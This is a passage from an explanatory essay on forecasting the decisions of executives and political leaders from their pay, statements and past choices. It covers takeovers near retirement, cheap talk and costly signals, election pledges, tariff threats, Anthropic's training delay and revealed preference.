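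Lenders matter mostly when a company is close to breaching its debt covenants, the conditions attached to its loans. Only 27% of executives at listed companies said that avoiding a breach was a reason to meet earnings benchmarks, but the figure was 37% at unprofitable companies and 70% at private ones. Several interviewees also said that big write-offs often follow a change of management, because the new managers can blame their predecessors for the loss.

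There are reasons for caution about all these percentages. Only 10.4% of the executives who received the survey completed it, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and what they say they would do may differ from what they do. The 78% who said they would sacrifice value were answering a question about smoother earnings, although Edmans, Fang and Lewellen cite the figure as being about earnings targets. Two-thirds of that 78% would make only a small sacrifice. (Researchers have since tried to get answers from language models that imitate finance chiefs.)

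### Selling the company near retirement

Chief executives usually lose their jobs when their companies are acquired, and few find another at a listed company. The loss should be smaller for those who were about to retire anyway. In *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions*, Jenter and Lewellen (2015) looked for an effect on takeovers of US listed companies from 1989 to 2007. They estimated that a company's chance of receiving a successful bid in a given year was 4.4% when its chief executive was just below retirement age and 5.8% when the chief executive was 64 to 66.

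Buyers paid similar premiums for companies with older and younger chief executives, so the older ones don't seem to have accepted poor offers in order to leave. The rise in takeovers at retirement age was also smaller at well-governed companies. It fell from 2.4 percentage points to 0.7 with a one standard deviation improvement in a governance index that included board independence and the chief executive's own shareholding. This suggests that younger executives at badly governed companies were turning down offers that their shareholders would have liked.

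In *Who Initiates Takeovers?*, Eckbo, Norli and Thorburn (2026) checked whether chief executives put their companies up for sale as they approach 65. They read the filings that companies make when they agree to merge, which describe who contacted whom, and could identify who took the first step in 4,636 US bids from 1996 to 2016. The company being bought started the process alone in 43% of cases and jointly with the bidder in another 12%.

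Executives aged 64 to 66 were no more likely to start a sale than those aged 54 to 58, and their estimated odds were 33% lower. Bidders were more likely to approach companies whose chief executives were 59 to 63, with odds about 35% higher. They may expect less resistance from someone with only a few years left to lose. The evidence for this is weaker, since it rests partly on one age group whose result is only just statistically significant, and the filings don't record approaches that led to nothing. But retirement seems to matter more for whether a chief executive accepts an offer than for whether they put the company up for sale.

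Eckbo and colleagues found that companies were much less likely to start a sale when the chief executive had more unvested equity, and more likely when the chief executive had more vested equity. The first result is the opposite of what the payout alone would predict, because executives who lose their jobs in a sale can usually keep shares that would otherwise have taken years to vest. The researchers suggest that a sale would also end a series of valuable future awards. A forecaster therefore has to weigh those lost awards against the payout in the contract, which is easier to look up.

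Companies with poor share returns, high debts and little cash were also more likely to put themselves up for sale than similar companies without those problems. Large shareholders and activists took the first documented step in only one or two in every hundred bids, though the filings may understate their influence because the company's own board approves the account in them.

The figures for retirement age may also be out of date, because chief executives are now appointed later and someone appointed at 60 may not plan to leave at 65. An analysis of more than 50,500 chief executives found that the average American chief executive is now 61, a decade older than in 2000, and that the average age at appointment has risen from just under 48 to 55 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

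### From an average effect to one decision

Effects of this size are mostly too small to forecast what one executive will do. Jenter and Lewellen's estimates imply about 44 takeovers a year among 1,000 companies with chief executives just below retirement age, and about 58 among 1,000 companies with chief executives aged 64 to 66. The difference is only 14 companies in 1,000, so the right forecast for any one company in either group is still that nobody will buy it this year.

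Taking age into account improves accuracy only very slightly. If the true chance of a takeover is 5.8%, a forecaster who says 5.8% will have an average Brier score of 0.1093, and one who ignores age and says 4.4% will score 0.1097. Retirement age multiplies the odds of a takeover by about 1.3. Evidence of that strength would raise a forecast of 20% to only 25%.

News releases give a similar result. Suppose a company averages one discretionary announcement every two months, at random times. The chance of at least one in a given month is 39%, and a 20% increase in the rate raises that to 45%.

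How much an incentive to cut investment changes the forecast depends on how much a company's spending varies for other reasons. If the median company's investment is equally likely to rise or fall next year, and the change has a standard deviation of $8 million (an invented figure), an incentive that lowers expected investment by $1.8 million raises the chance of a cut from 50% to about 59%. If spending varies less, the same incentive raises the chance of a cut by more.

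These averages can also hide large differences between executives. An average cut of $1.8 million could mean that nearly every chief executive trims a little, or that one in ten cuts $18 million and the rest cut nothing. In the second case, a forecaster who could identify the one in ten would do much better than one who relied on the average. A forecaster could start with companies where a lot of equity vests at once, earnings are close to the target and no large shareholder is watching. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that the link between vesting and cuts was generally weaker at companies with more large shareholders. But multiplying several such factors together is unlikely to give a reliable number, because the studies mostly measured them one at a time.

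Someone who makes hundreds of forecasts, such as an investor with a large portfolio, can profit from these small improvements. For a single company, it makes more sense to start from the base rate, adjust it slightly for pay and age, and save any large adjustment for direct evidence, such as news that the board has hired a bank to look for buyers.

### Does a chief executive have a personal style?

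Two executives with identical contracts may still choose differently. In 2003 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar published a study of managers who had worked at more than one company, which let them separate a manager's habits from the company's. They found that differences between managers explained a significant part of the variation in how companies invest, borrow and organise themselves. If so, a forecaster should look at how a new chief executive ran their last company.

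But a board that wants to make acquisitions will probably choose a manager who has made them before, so the acquisitions that follow may reflect the board's plan as much as the manager's taste. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, therefore looked at departures that had nothing to do with the company's situation, such as deaths. If each manager brings a distinctive style, the company's policies should change unusually sharply after such a change of manager, but the study found that they didn't.

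Policies did change sharply after other departures, such as when a board forced someone out. The changes were larger when the company probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues take this as a sign that managers may differ in ways that matter, and that boards choose them for those differences. They doubt that managers carry a style from one employer to the next, and they consider the standard statistical test for style unsuitable. Company policies drift slowly, so they will often differ between two five-year periods whoever is in charge, and researchers can easily mistake that difference for a manager's influence.

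The objection seems strong enough to change how a forecaster should treat a new appointment. The reason for the vacancy is probably more informative than the newcomer's habits. If the last chief executive died and the board was happy with the strategy, continuity is the better guess. If the board forced the last one out and hired a famous cost-cutter, it is reasonable to expect cuts, because the board evidently wants them.

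### Founders and nonprofit parents

All of this assumes that a board can dismiss the chief executive and cares about the share price. At some of the world's most important companies, at least one of these assumptions is false.

Founders often keep control through shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 14% of a company's shares, and each of those carries ten votes while every other share carries one, the founder has 1.4/(1.4 + 0.86), or 62%, of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta through such shares, and takes a salary of $1. His main financial incentive is the value of his shares, which a pay table doesn't show. A founder with 14% of a $100 billion company loses $700 million when the shares fall by 5%, far more than most hired executives could lose. But the founder doesn't risk being fired, and can therefore pursue an expensive idea for years while the shares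 fall. Forecasters who rely on pressure from investors will tend to predict a retreat too early.

Forecasting leaders' decisions from their pay can mislead when a nonprofit controls the company, as one did at OpenAI in 2023. The nonprofit's board owed its duty to a mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. The chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that May that he had no equity in the company. The board dismissed him on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three of the four directors who removed him were independent and held no equity, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

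A forecaster would have learned almost nothing useful from Altman's pay, and would have been wrong to assume that no board would remove a successful chief executive. But money mattered a great deal to what happened next. OpenAI's employees held equity and expected to sell some of it in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and within five days Altman was on his way back with a mostly new board. The employees may also have been loyal to him or angry at the board, so their equity can't explain everything. The directors had the legal power to decide, but they were constrained by employees who could quit, much as a prime minister is constrained by coalition partners.

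The dismissal would have been hard to forecast from incentives of any kind. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about finances or product safety. The reversal was more predictable, at least for someone who had asked on the first day who could make the decision unworkable.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and received a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's. The nonprofit can therefore dismiss the chief executive through the directors it appoints. It has a large financial interest in the company's value, but its mission may sometimes require it to accept a loss.

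## When leaders do what they say

Leaders often say what they are going to do, in manifestos, threats, investment plans and speeches. Forecasters who work from incentives tend to discount these *stated preferences*, sometimes to their cost, as with India's nuclear tests of 1998, which the governing party's manifesto had foreshadowed. The case for ignoring what leaders say goes like this:

1. Making a statement costs a leader nothing.
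2. Going back on it costs nothing either.
3. The leader wants people to believe the statement whether or not it is true.
4. So the leader would say the same thing in either case, and the statement tells a listener nothing.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. But many of the statements that forecasters care about fail at least one of them.

### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* if neither making it nor breaking it directly harms the speaker. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that such a statement can still matter to the speaker, because listeners act on it. In their example, Sally applies to a company that has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and she faces no penalty for lying about her ability. If an able person would be bored in the easy job and a less able person would be miserable in the hard one, Sally has no reason to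 lie, and the company can believe her. If the hard job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim to be able even if she weren't, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

Most leaders want roughly, but not exactly, what their listeners want. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from such a leader. Suppose a defence minister knows how much extra money the army needs, anywhere from nothing to $100 million, with every figure equally likely. Parliament wants to grant exactly what the army needs, while the minister wants $10 million more. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the actual grant and the one it wants.

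Parliament can't trust a precise figure, because a minister whose army needed $40 million would ask for $50 million, but it can trust a vague one. Suppose the minister calls the need "modest" when it is below $30 million and "large" when it is above, and parliament grants the average of each range, $15 million or $65 million. A minister whose army needs exactly $30 million would like $40 million, which is $25 million away from both grants, and so has no preference between them. With a smaller need the minister prefers the smaller grant, and with a larger need the larger one, so the minister has no reason to lie.

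When the minister wants $10 million too much, parliament can believe at most two such categories. It could believe up to five if the minister wanted only $2 million too much, and none at $25 million or more. Similarly, when a leader's aims partly conflict with the audience's, a forecaster can believe the general direction of a statement but not the exact number.

Talk carries no information when one side's gain is the other's loss, or when the speaker wants the same response whatever the facts are, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024). There is always an equilibrium in which listeners ignore what speakers say and speakers have no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin consider that outcome absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie. They also note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests.

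Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for statements about what the speaker intends to do. The speaker should want listeners to believe the statement only if it is true, and should have a reason to carry it out if they do believe it. A carmaker's announcement of which charging plug its next models will use passes both tests. If the carmaker planned to use a different plug, it would want suppliers to know. If suppliers believe the announcement, they will build chargers for the announced plug, which gives the carmaker a reason to use it. A government's vow never to pay ransoms fails both tests, because the government wants kidnappers to believe the vow even if it is false, and has a reason to pay once they have taken a hostage.

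Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even a private threat can be dangerous to make, because it changes how the other state sees the one making it. A state that cares little about an issue may therefore keep quiet, so the other side can take a threat as evidence that the issue matters to the state making it.

### How a signal becomes costly

Leaders who want others to believe them can send a signal that someone who didn't mean it would have reason to avoid. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways to do this. The first is to *sink costs* by spending money at the start, for instance to mobilise troops. The second is to *tie hands* by creating a penalty for backing down, for instance by making a public commitment voters will remember.

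Moving troops shows that a leader is willing to fight only if it costs more than a bluffer would spend. Suppose that making a rival retreat is worth 80 to a leader who is willing to fight and 50 to a leader who is bluffing. If moving troops costs 20, both leaders will do it, and the rival learns nothing. If it costs 60, only the leader who is willing to fight will do it. A sincere leader can lose less by tying their hands, because they never incur the penalty for backing down. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, though this creates a greater risk of war because they can't easily back down.

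Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds of costly signal. *Instalment costs* fall due later, whatever happens, like the upkeep of an overseas base. *Reducible costs* are paid now, but the leader can recover them by following through, as when a company puts down a deposit on machinery for a factory it has promised to build. In his experiments, large costs made a signal more believable than a free one, but small costs did not unless they were reducible. The experiments measured whether people believed a signal, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often real leaders follow through.

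### Election pledges

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that went on to govern fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges at least in part. Yet voters generally expect politicians to break their promises. In 31 of the 33 countries in one international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep them.

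In an earlier version of the paper, which covered somewhat fewer pledges and campaigns, governing parties at least partly kept 5,044 of 8,547 pledges, or 59%. Thomson and colleagues found large differences between countries and types of government.

| Who made the pledges | Share kept at least partly |
|---|---|
| UK single-party majority governments | 86% |
| Swedish single-party minority governments | 87% |
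| Swedish majority coalition | 68% |
| US presidents' parties | over 60% |
| German opposition parties | 45% |

A party is much less likely to keep its pledges when it shares power with another. After allowing for other factors, the odds that a party in a majority coalition kept a pledge were about a third of the odds for a party governing alone with a majority. If the single party had an 80% chance of keeping a given pledge, the coalition party's chance would be about 58%. A party governing alone without a majority did no worse than one with a majority. Canada's Liberals at least partly kept 72% of their pledges during a minority government that lasted just over a year.

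Within a coalition, the prime minister's party had 85% higher odds of keeping a pledge than a junior partner did. If a junior partner had a 50% chance, the prime minister's party would have had about a 65% chance. Neither control of the relevant ministry nor the ideological distance between the partners made a significant difference. A forecaster should therefore consider whether the prime minister's party made the promise before considering which party runs the department. A pledge is also more likely to be kept if another governing party made a similar one.

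Some of these pledges were easy to keep. The researchers counted 755 promises to leave something as it was, and governing parties kept 89% of them. Without those, the overall share kept falls from 59% to 56%. The researchers also left out governments that lasted less than a year, which probably kept fewer promises. They counted only pledges that someone could check, so a promise to "ensure respect for families" didn't qualify. The results don't show how often parties keep the vague promises that make up much of a campaign speech.

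German opposition parties didn't govern, yet 45% of their pledges came about at least partly. This happened because governing parties had promised something similar or because any government would have done it. So governing parties would probably have done some of what they promised even without promising it.

The rates also cover a whole term. If a pledge has a 59% chance of being fulfilled within four years, and its yearly chance stays constant until it is fulfilled, its chance in the first year is only about 20%.

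Parties keep more of their promises than voters expect. One reason may be that party programmes are written partly for the party's own factions, which want the policies and will complain if they don't get them. Most pledges also probably reflect what the party's politicians want to do anyway. The study can't distinguish between these reasons, but a forecaster can use the rate at which parties keep promises without knowing which is right.

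### Tariff threats

Donald Trump's threats to impose tariffs have a much worse record. In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Donald Trump carries out only 1 in 4 tariff threats* reported on 49 threats and new trade investigations since his election in November 2024. Trump had fully carried out about a quarter and had withdrawn or not yet imposed another 43%. The rest presumably included partial tariffs and investigations still under way. Bloomberg also found that the threats he walked back tended to be the most attention-grabbing, such as those that would have raised the average US tariff drastically.

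Nobody seems to have published an updated count. The closest thing is *The Emperor's Wardrobe Malfunction* (2026), an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS 18 months into Trump's term. It describes a similar pattern. Trump often dropped his more extreme threats. He carried out his threat against Brazil, but with so many exceptions that the effect would be small, and a new 50% tariff on Canada covered less than 5% of imports from there.

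Trump carried out his tariff threats only in part. Taking them literally would have been a mistake, but a forecaster who dismissed them as empty would have been badly wrong. According to York and Durante of the Tax Foundation, a US research group, the average rate that importers actually paid rose from 2.4% in 2024 to 7.7% in 2025, the highest since 1947. *IEEPA Tariffs Are Down from April Threats* (York and Kraschel, 2025) estimates that Trump's tariffs under emergency powers would have added 23.2 percentage points to the average rate if he had imposed them as first proposed. By mid-November 2025 they added 10.8 points, a little under half. *The Incidence of Tariffs* (Gopinath and Neiman, 2025) puts the rates importers actually paid at only half of the official ones, because of exemptions, shipping lags and gaps in enforcement.

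### When dropping a threat keeps a promise

Most of these threats were conditional. "I will impose a tariff unless you do X" is a promise to act if the target refuses and, at least implicitly, a promise not to act if it agrees. The target can agree or refuse, and the leader can then impose the tariff or not, so there are four possible results.

| | Target gives way | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
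| Leader imposes the tariff | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| Leader drops the threat | Keeps the promise | Breaks it |

A count of tariffs imposed doesn't distinguish threats a leader dropped after the other side made concessions from plans he didn't carry out. In January 2025, Trump threatened Colombia with a 25% tariff on all its goods, and Colombia accepted his terms the same day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade and Tariff Calendar 2025*. He then dropped the threat, as he had offered to do. *These Trump tariff threats never materialized in 2025* (Grantham-Philips, 2025) lists two more tariffs that he didn't impose. Trump threatened a 200% tariff on European wine and spirits unless the European Union removed a planned tariff on American whiskey. The EU postponed its tariff, and he didn't impose his. He also announced a 100% tariff on foreign films, with no condition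 that anyone could meet, and hadn't imposed it by the end of the year.

Suppose a leader makes 100 conditional threats. The targets give way in 40 cases, and the leader drops those threats. The leader acts in 25 of the other 60. The leader has then carried out 25% of all the threats, but 42% of those that the targets defied. Forecasters need both rates. The probability that a threatened tariff takes effect is the probability that the target refuses multiplied by the probability that the leader then acts. Someone advising the target on whether to refuse needs only the probability that the leader acts after a refusal.

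When a leader drops a threat after claiming a concession, someone has to judge whether the target really gave way. If the leader will accept almost anything as a concession, the dropped threat is closer to a bluff. In January 2026 Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs unless he got a deal to buy Greenland. European leaders threatened to retaliate, US markets fell, and he dropped the threat after announcing a framework agreement whose details were unclear. He presented this as a success, but it wasn't the purchase he had demanded. NDTV's *Donald Trump Has Threatened To Impose More Tariffs Than He Actually Has*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, quotes law professor Tim Meyer on how other countries respond: "You let him announce a deal and you hope it goes away." CSIS similarly describes the agreements as often unenforceable frameworks. Lincicome (2026), in *Trump's Vaunted 'Trade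 Deals' Are Much Less than Meet the Eye*, calls the whole approach a failure as foreign policy.

Whether Trump carried out a threat seems to have depended more on what he stood to lose than on how firmly he worded it. He announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner on 2 April 2025 and paused most of them seven days later, after markets had tumbled. He lowered the tariffs on China after it said it would block exports of rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need. In January 2026 he declared tariffs on Iran's trading partners "effective immediately". The Institute of Geoeconomics' *When Is a Tariff Threat Not a Tariff Threat?* notes that he did not follow up. Those partners include China and India, so imposing the tariffs would have endangered other negotiations.

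Promises that depend on somebody else's agreement are harder to keep. Trump's trade adviser, Peter Navarro, predicted 90 deals in 90 days after the April tariff pause. PBS News' *Trump's tariff blitz produces few trade deals but lots of uncertainty* (2025) reported two by 9 July 2025, when the 90 days ended. Trump needed other governments to agree to a deal, whereas he could impose a tariff by signing an order, at least until the Supreme Court struck down his use of emergency powers in February 2026.

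The figure of a quarter could change, both because of the court's ruling and because targets learn. Once targets expect a leader to back down, fewer of them will give in, and the leader will have to carry out more threats or drop more of them without gaining anything. A leader's record is therefore useful evidence about the next threat, although inference from past choices has its own problems, but the record also changes how the next target behaves.

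### Plans and promises in business

Companies' investment plans are among the more reliable of leaders' statements. In *Expectations and Investment*, Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016) compared chief financial officers' answers to a quarterly Duke University survey with what their companies later spent, and found that the plans were a good guide to actual investment. Finance chiefs who expected faster earnings growth planned to invest more, and their companies did. These expectations contained information missing from standard measures, such as the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of its assets.

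The same finance chiefs were not especially good at forecasting earnings. They tended to assume that recent growth would continue, so their errors were predictable from past results. A forecaster can therefore trust a finance chief's plan to build a factory without trusting the sales forecast that justifies it, because even an overly optimistic forecast leads to real spending.

The survey's confidentiality probably helps, since a finance chief gains nothing by giving misleading answers. Executives do have a reason to mislead investors, because they want a high share price, but their statements to investors are still informative. In *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, Jha, Qian and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT read transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, and rate how much each company expected to raise or cut capital spending. The ratings agreed closely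 with finance chiefs' survey answers. They also predicted capital spending up to nine quarters ahead, after allowing for other predictors of investment.

Executives on these calls have some reason to be accurate. They face the same analysts again three months later, and US law punishes statements they know to be false, though it protects honest forecasts that turn out wrong. They can still depart from a plan when they have a stronger incentive, such as the pressure to meet earnings targets that Graham and colleagues found.

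Statements of corporate purpose have been much worse predictors of what leaders do. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a statement committing 181 of them to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Many commentators took it as a break with the idea that companies exist for their shareholders. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita checked whether it was in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022).

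For "Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?", Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita read the corporate documents of more than 100 public companies that had joined the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement, which promised to deliver value to all stakeholders. Many of the companies had updated their governance guidelines by the end of 2020, but they generally hadn't added anything that improved the standing of employees or other stakeholders, and most kept language that put shareholders first. Directors' pay remained tied to shareholder value. When shareholders proposed that companies put the statement into practice, most of the companies replied that joining it didn't require any changes.

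Bebchuk and Tallarita had earlier asked companies who had approved their decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, only one said its board had. A chief executive who intended to change a company's purpose would normally consult the board, which has the power to change the guidelines. Almost none did, which was a strong hint, available within months, that little would follow.

The documents can't rule out that companies treated workers or suppliers better without changing a document, or that they already did so. But a statement helps forecast a decision only if it predicts a change, and a company that says it doesn't need to change anything has given little reason to expect one.

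### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave forecasters an unusually clear statement to compare with an action. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. By itself this was close to cheap talk, since it committed his company to little and might have won it goodwill.

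Anthropic also had a strong incentive not to act on it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, described the intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Someone who forecast only from that pressure would have expected Anthropic to keep to its schedule.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted it.

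Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. In Fearon's terms, the lost time is mostly a sunk cost, because Anthropic can't get it back whatever its rivals do.

There are reasons to think the net cost was lower. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors were also reacting to the rest of the essay, and perhaps to other things, but they evidently didn't think the delay would do serious damage. Amodei says that a reputation for responsible practices helps Anthropic recruit. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company chose a delay for safety or would have needed it anyway.

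The training delay's effect on the wider world looks small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the group, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but not far enough. The two-to-three-day estimate doesn't measure how much the delay hurt Anthropic. A company that waits while its competitors carry on can lose a good deal of ground without changing much else.

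Anthropic also said that it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. This resembles Quek's instalment costs because the wait recurs with every such model. But Anthropic could easily abandon it, since the company calls the wait an experiment and ending it wouldn't clearly break a promise. The wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the commitment as hopelessly inadequate.

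Suppose that before the six-week delay, a forecaster saw a 10% chance that Anthropic would ever accept a six-month delay for safety. A company willing to accept six months might have, say, a 90% chance of accepting six weeks. A company unwilling to accept six months might still have a 45% chance of accepting six weeks, to gain goodwill or to encourage laws that would also bind its rivals. The six-week delay is then twice as likely from the first kind of company, so the forecast rises from 10% to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but the result seems about right. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up weeks, but much weaker evidence that it will give up months, because it has not yet given up that much time.

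### Which statements to rely on

A leader's power to carry out a statement is the best-supported sign of whether it is reliable. Across thousands of pledges, parties that governed alone were more likely to keep theirs. Navarro's trade deals and the Business Roundtable's statement both needed the agreement of people who hadn't given it. A forecaster can usually check from public information whether a leader has the necessary power before trying to judge sincerity.

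It is less clear how much precision helps. A precise, dated statement is easier to check, and a leader who breaks it has less room to deny it. But the pledge researchers excluded vague promises, so their figures can't show whether precise promises are kept more often, and Trump's tariff threats often named an exact rate and date. Precision probably helps most when somebody will punish a retreat. If nobody will, the better guide is whether the leader would still want to act after the audience has reacted.

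A promise that is usually kept can still be weak evidence if the outcome was likely anyway. Governing parties kept 89% of their promises to leave things as they were, but if 85% of such policies would have survived without a promise, the promise multiplies the odds of survival by only about 1.4. If a country has a 3% chance of facing a new US tariff in a given period and a threat raises this to 25%, the threat multiplies the odds by about 11, even though it probably won't be carried out. Ignoring the threat because Trump usually backs down would therefore mean discarding much stronger evidence than the promise.

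## What past decisions reveal

Because leaders' statements can mislead, forecasters often look at what leaders have already done. A governor who has vetoed four gun laws probably opposes a fifth. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a *revealed preference*. But a choice depends on the leader's beliefs and abilities as well as preferences, and the choice alone doesn't show how much each mattered.

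### From choices to preferences

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 to explain what shoppers buy. He started from their purchases because earlier theories had relied on the satisfaction people get from goods, which nobody could measure. If someone buys apples when they could have afforded pears, they reveal that they prefer apples.

Past decisions reveal a leader's preferences only if the choices are consistent. Someone who chooses A when B is available shouldn't choose B on another occasion when A is available. Suppose a finance minister closes a budget gap by raising fuel duty when she could have cut pensions. If she cuts pensions the next year, when she could have raised fuel duty again, no fixed ranking of the two policies explains both budgets. A cabinet can fail this test even if each of its members would pass it, because different majorities can form on different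 days.

The economist Amartya Sen showed that people whose wants are stable can still make choices that look inconsistent. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he describes a polite guest who takes nothing when only one apple is left in the basket, but takes that same apple when there are two. The guest's choice between that apple and nothing reverses, though their appetite and manners haven't changed. A legislator who won't rebel against the party alone but will join 20 colleagues is in a similar position.

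The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In one of his examples, Romeo kills himself because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he would rather die than live with her. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concludes that economists should abandon revealed preference, and says the problem is especially clear when they apply revealed preference to game theory. A government deciding whether to attack can't choose whether it wins, so its decision depends partly on what it expects the other side to do.

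Some philosophers still defend revealed preference theory, whose core Beck describes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* as the view that preferences are simply patterns in what people choose. Beck argues against reviving it, and Hausman (2023), after answering several critics, still considers it completely untenable. For a forecaster, a pattern can be enough as long as conditions stay the same. If a president has signed every farm bill for six years, he will very likely sign the next one, whether he likes farmers or fears them. His reason matters when conditions change, for example if farmers stop voting for his party.

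### Two governments that look the same

Suppose a government attacks its neighbour if its perceived chance of winning, multiplied by the value it puts on winning, exceeds what it would lose by attacking. Government A thinks it has a 40% chance and values winning at 100, while Government B thinks it has an 80% chance and values winning at 60.

| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of winning | 0.4 | 0.8 |
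| Value of winning | 100 | 60 |
| Expected gain from attacking | 40 | 48 |
| Decision when the cost is 50 | Stays put | Stays put |
| Decision when the cost is 45 | Stays put | Attacks |
| Decision when the cost is 50 and both see a 70% chance | Attacks | Stays put |

At a cost of 50, neither government attacks, so an observer can't tell them apart. If the cost falls to 45, only B attacks. If the cost stays at 50 but a neighbour's failed military exercise convinces both governments that an attack has a 70% chance of success, the expected gain is 70 for A and 42 for B, so only A attacks. Which government is more aggressive therefore depends on what changes.

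An observer who watched B at many different costs could work out that it attacks whenever the cost is below 48. That is enough to forecast how B will respond to another change in cost, but not how it will respond to a change in its beliefs, because 48 could be 0.8 × 60, 0.6 × 80 or 0.48 × 100. To separate B's chance of winning from the value it places on winning, the forecaster needs other evidence about one of them, such as a leaked military assessment of the chance of winning.

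The problem gets worse if leaders also make mistakes in reasoning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a machine could learn people's goals by watching them. They treat a person as a goal plus a *planner*, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes the person's biases and errors. They prove that for any goal and any behaviour, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour.

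A prime minister who calls an early election and loses it may have wanted to stay in office and misjudged the voters, or he may have wanted to leave and planned the loss well. He may also have been so impulsive that he would have called the election whatever he wanted. More observations would not show which explanation is right, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

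Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also fails to identify their goal. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that the person's goal is to do exactly what they do. And for any sensible explanation there is another, about equally simple, in which the person has the opposite goal and is trying to fail. Ruling these out requires assumptions about how people reason, which can't come from the behaviour alone.

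This is less damaging to forecasting than it sounds. Someone who knew what a leader would do in every situation could forecast perfectly without knowing why. In practice, forecasters have seen the leader in only a few situations, so they need some explanation of those decisions to predict the next one. The more closely the next situation resembles the earlier ones, the less the choice of explanation matters. Past decisions should therefore be most useful where leaders make the same kind of choice repeatedly.

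### Voting records

Legislators vote hundreds of times a year, nearly always yes or no. In the 1980s the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed a model that uses these votes to estimate a position for each member of the US Congress. In its simplest version, the positions lie on a line from left to right. Each vote has a dividing point, and the model predicts that members on one side of it will vote yes and members on the other will vote no. A computer finds the positions and dividing points that best fit the votes.

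Suppose the line runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and a bill would move policy from 0.4 to −0.2. The dividing point is halfway between them, at 0.1. A senator at 0 is closer to the bill than to existing policy and should vote for it, while a senator at 0.3 should vote against it. A senator at 0.12 is so close to the dividing point that the model's prediction is little better than a coin toss.

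Poole and Rosenthal placed members of Congress along a single line, and those positions correctly classify about 83% of the individual votes cast from 1789 to 1985. Guessing that every member votes with the majority would get about two-thirds right. They also found that members' positions have been very stable since the Second World War, so Congress changes mainly because new members replace old ones. This fits what Lee and colleagues found about legislators after close elections. But members who switch parties often change how they vote sharply.

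The 83% overstates how well the model forecasts, because the computer chose each dividing point after seeing the vote. For a new bill, the forecaster has to estimate the dividing point before the vote. If the bill in the example would actually move policy to −0.4, the dividing point is 0 rather than 0.1, and the model predicts that every senator between the two will vote no instead of yes. Early announcements can help with the estimate. If a senator at 0.05 has promised to vote yes and one at 0.2 has promised to vote no, the dividing point probably lies between 0.05 and 0.2.

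The positions don't show what legislators want. A senator at 0.3 may have moderate convictions, a moderate state or a party leader who insists on moderation. The model works without separating these influences because they usually stay the same from one vote to the next.

### The Taylor rule

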